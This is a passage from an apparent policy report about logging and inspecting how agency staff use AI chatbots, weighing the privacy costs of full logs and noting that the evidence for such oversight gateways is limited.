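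Inspectors have lacked such records. The VA's inspectors, for example, could not measure how common it was to use the chatbots for clinical work. A log with data labels would have let them count the requests that contained patient information, though it would have missed clinicians who gave up and used something else.

A full log also has drawbacks, since it would hold medical details and the names of people under investigation, and would let managers see what each employee asked. Staff who expect punishment for honest mistakes may select the safest-looking entry, which would make the log less accurate. An agency could let only the inspector and the officials who answer escalations read the log, and could treat a caseworker who proposes a new use more leniently than one who hides it.

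The evidence for the parts of this design is much better than the evidence for the whole. Ansari counts 15 of the 20 mechanisms as based on commercial technology already in production, but that rating covers whether the technology is available, not how well it restrains anyone. Byun and Li found that their purpose labels added little storage or processing overhead. Jin and colleagues measured tampering, delay and cost. Claude Gov's risk scores show that a classified system can keep a record its supplier cannot see. None of these results shows how often staff would declare a false purpose, how often an official would turn down an escalated request, or whether an inspector who found a hidden use could get the agency to stop it. An agency could measure the first two by running a gateway in one regional office for a few months and having its inspector general check a sample of the entries against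 the case files.
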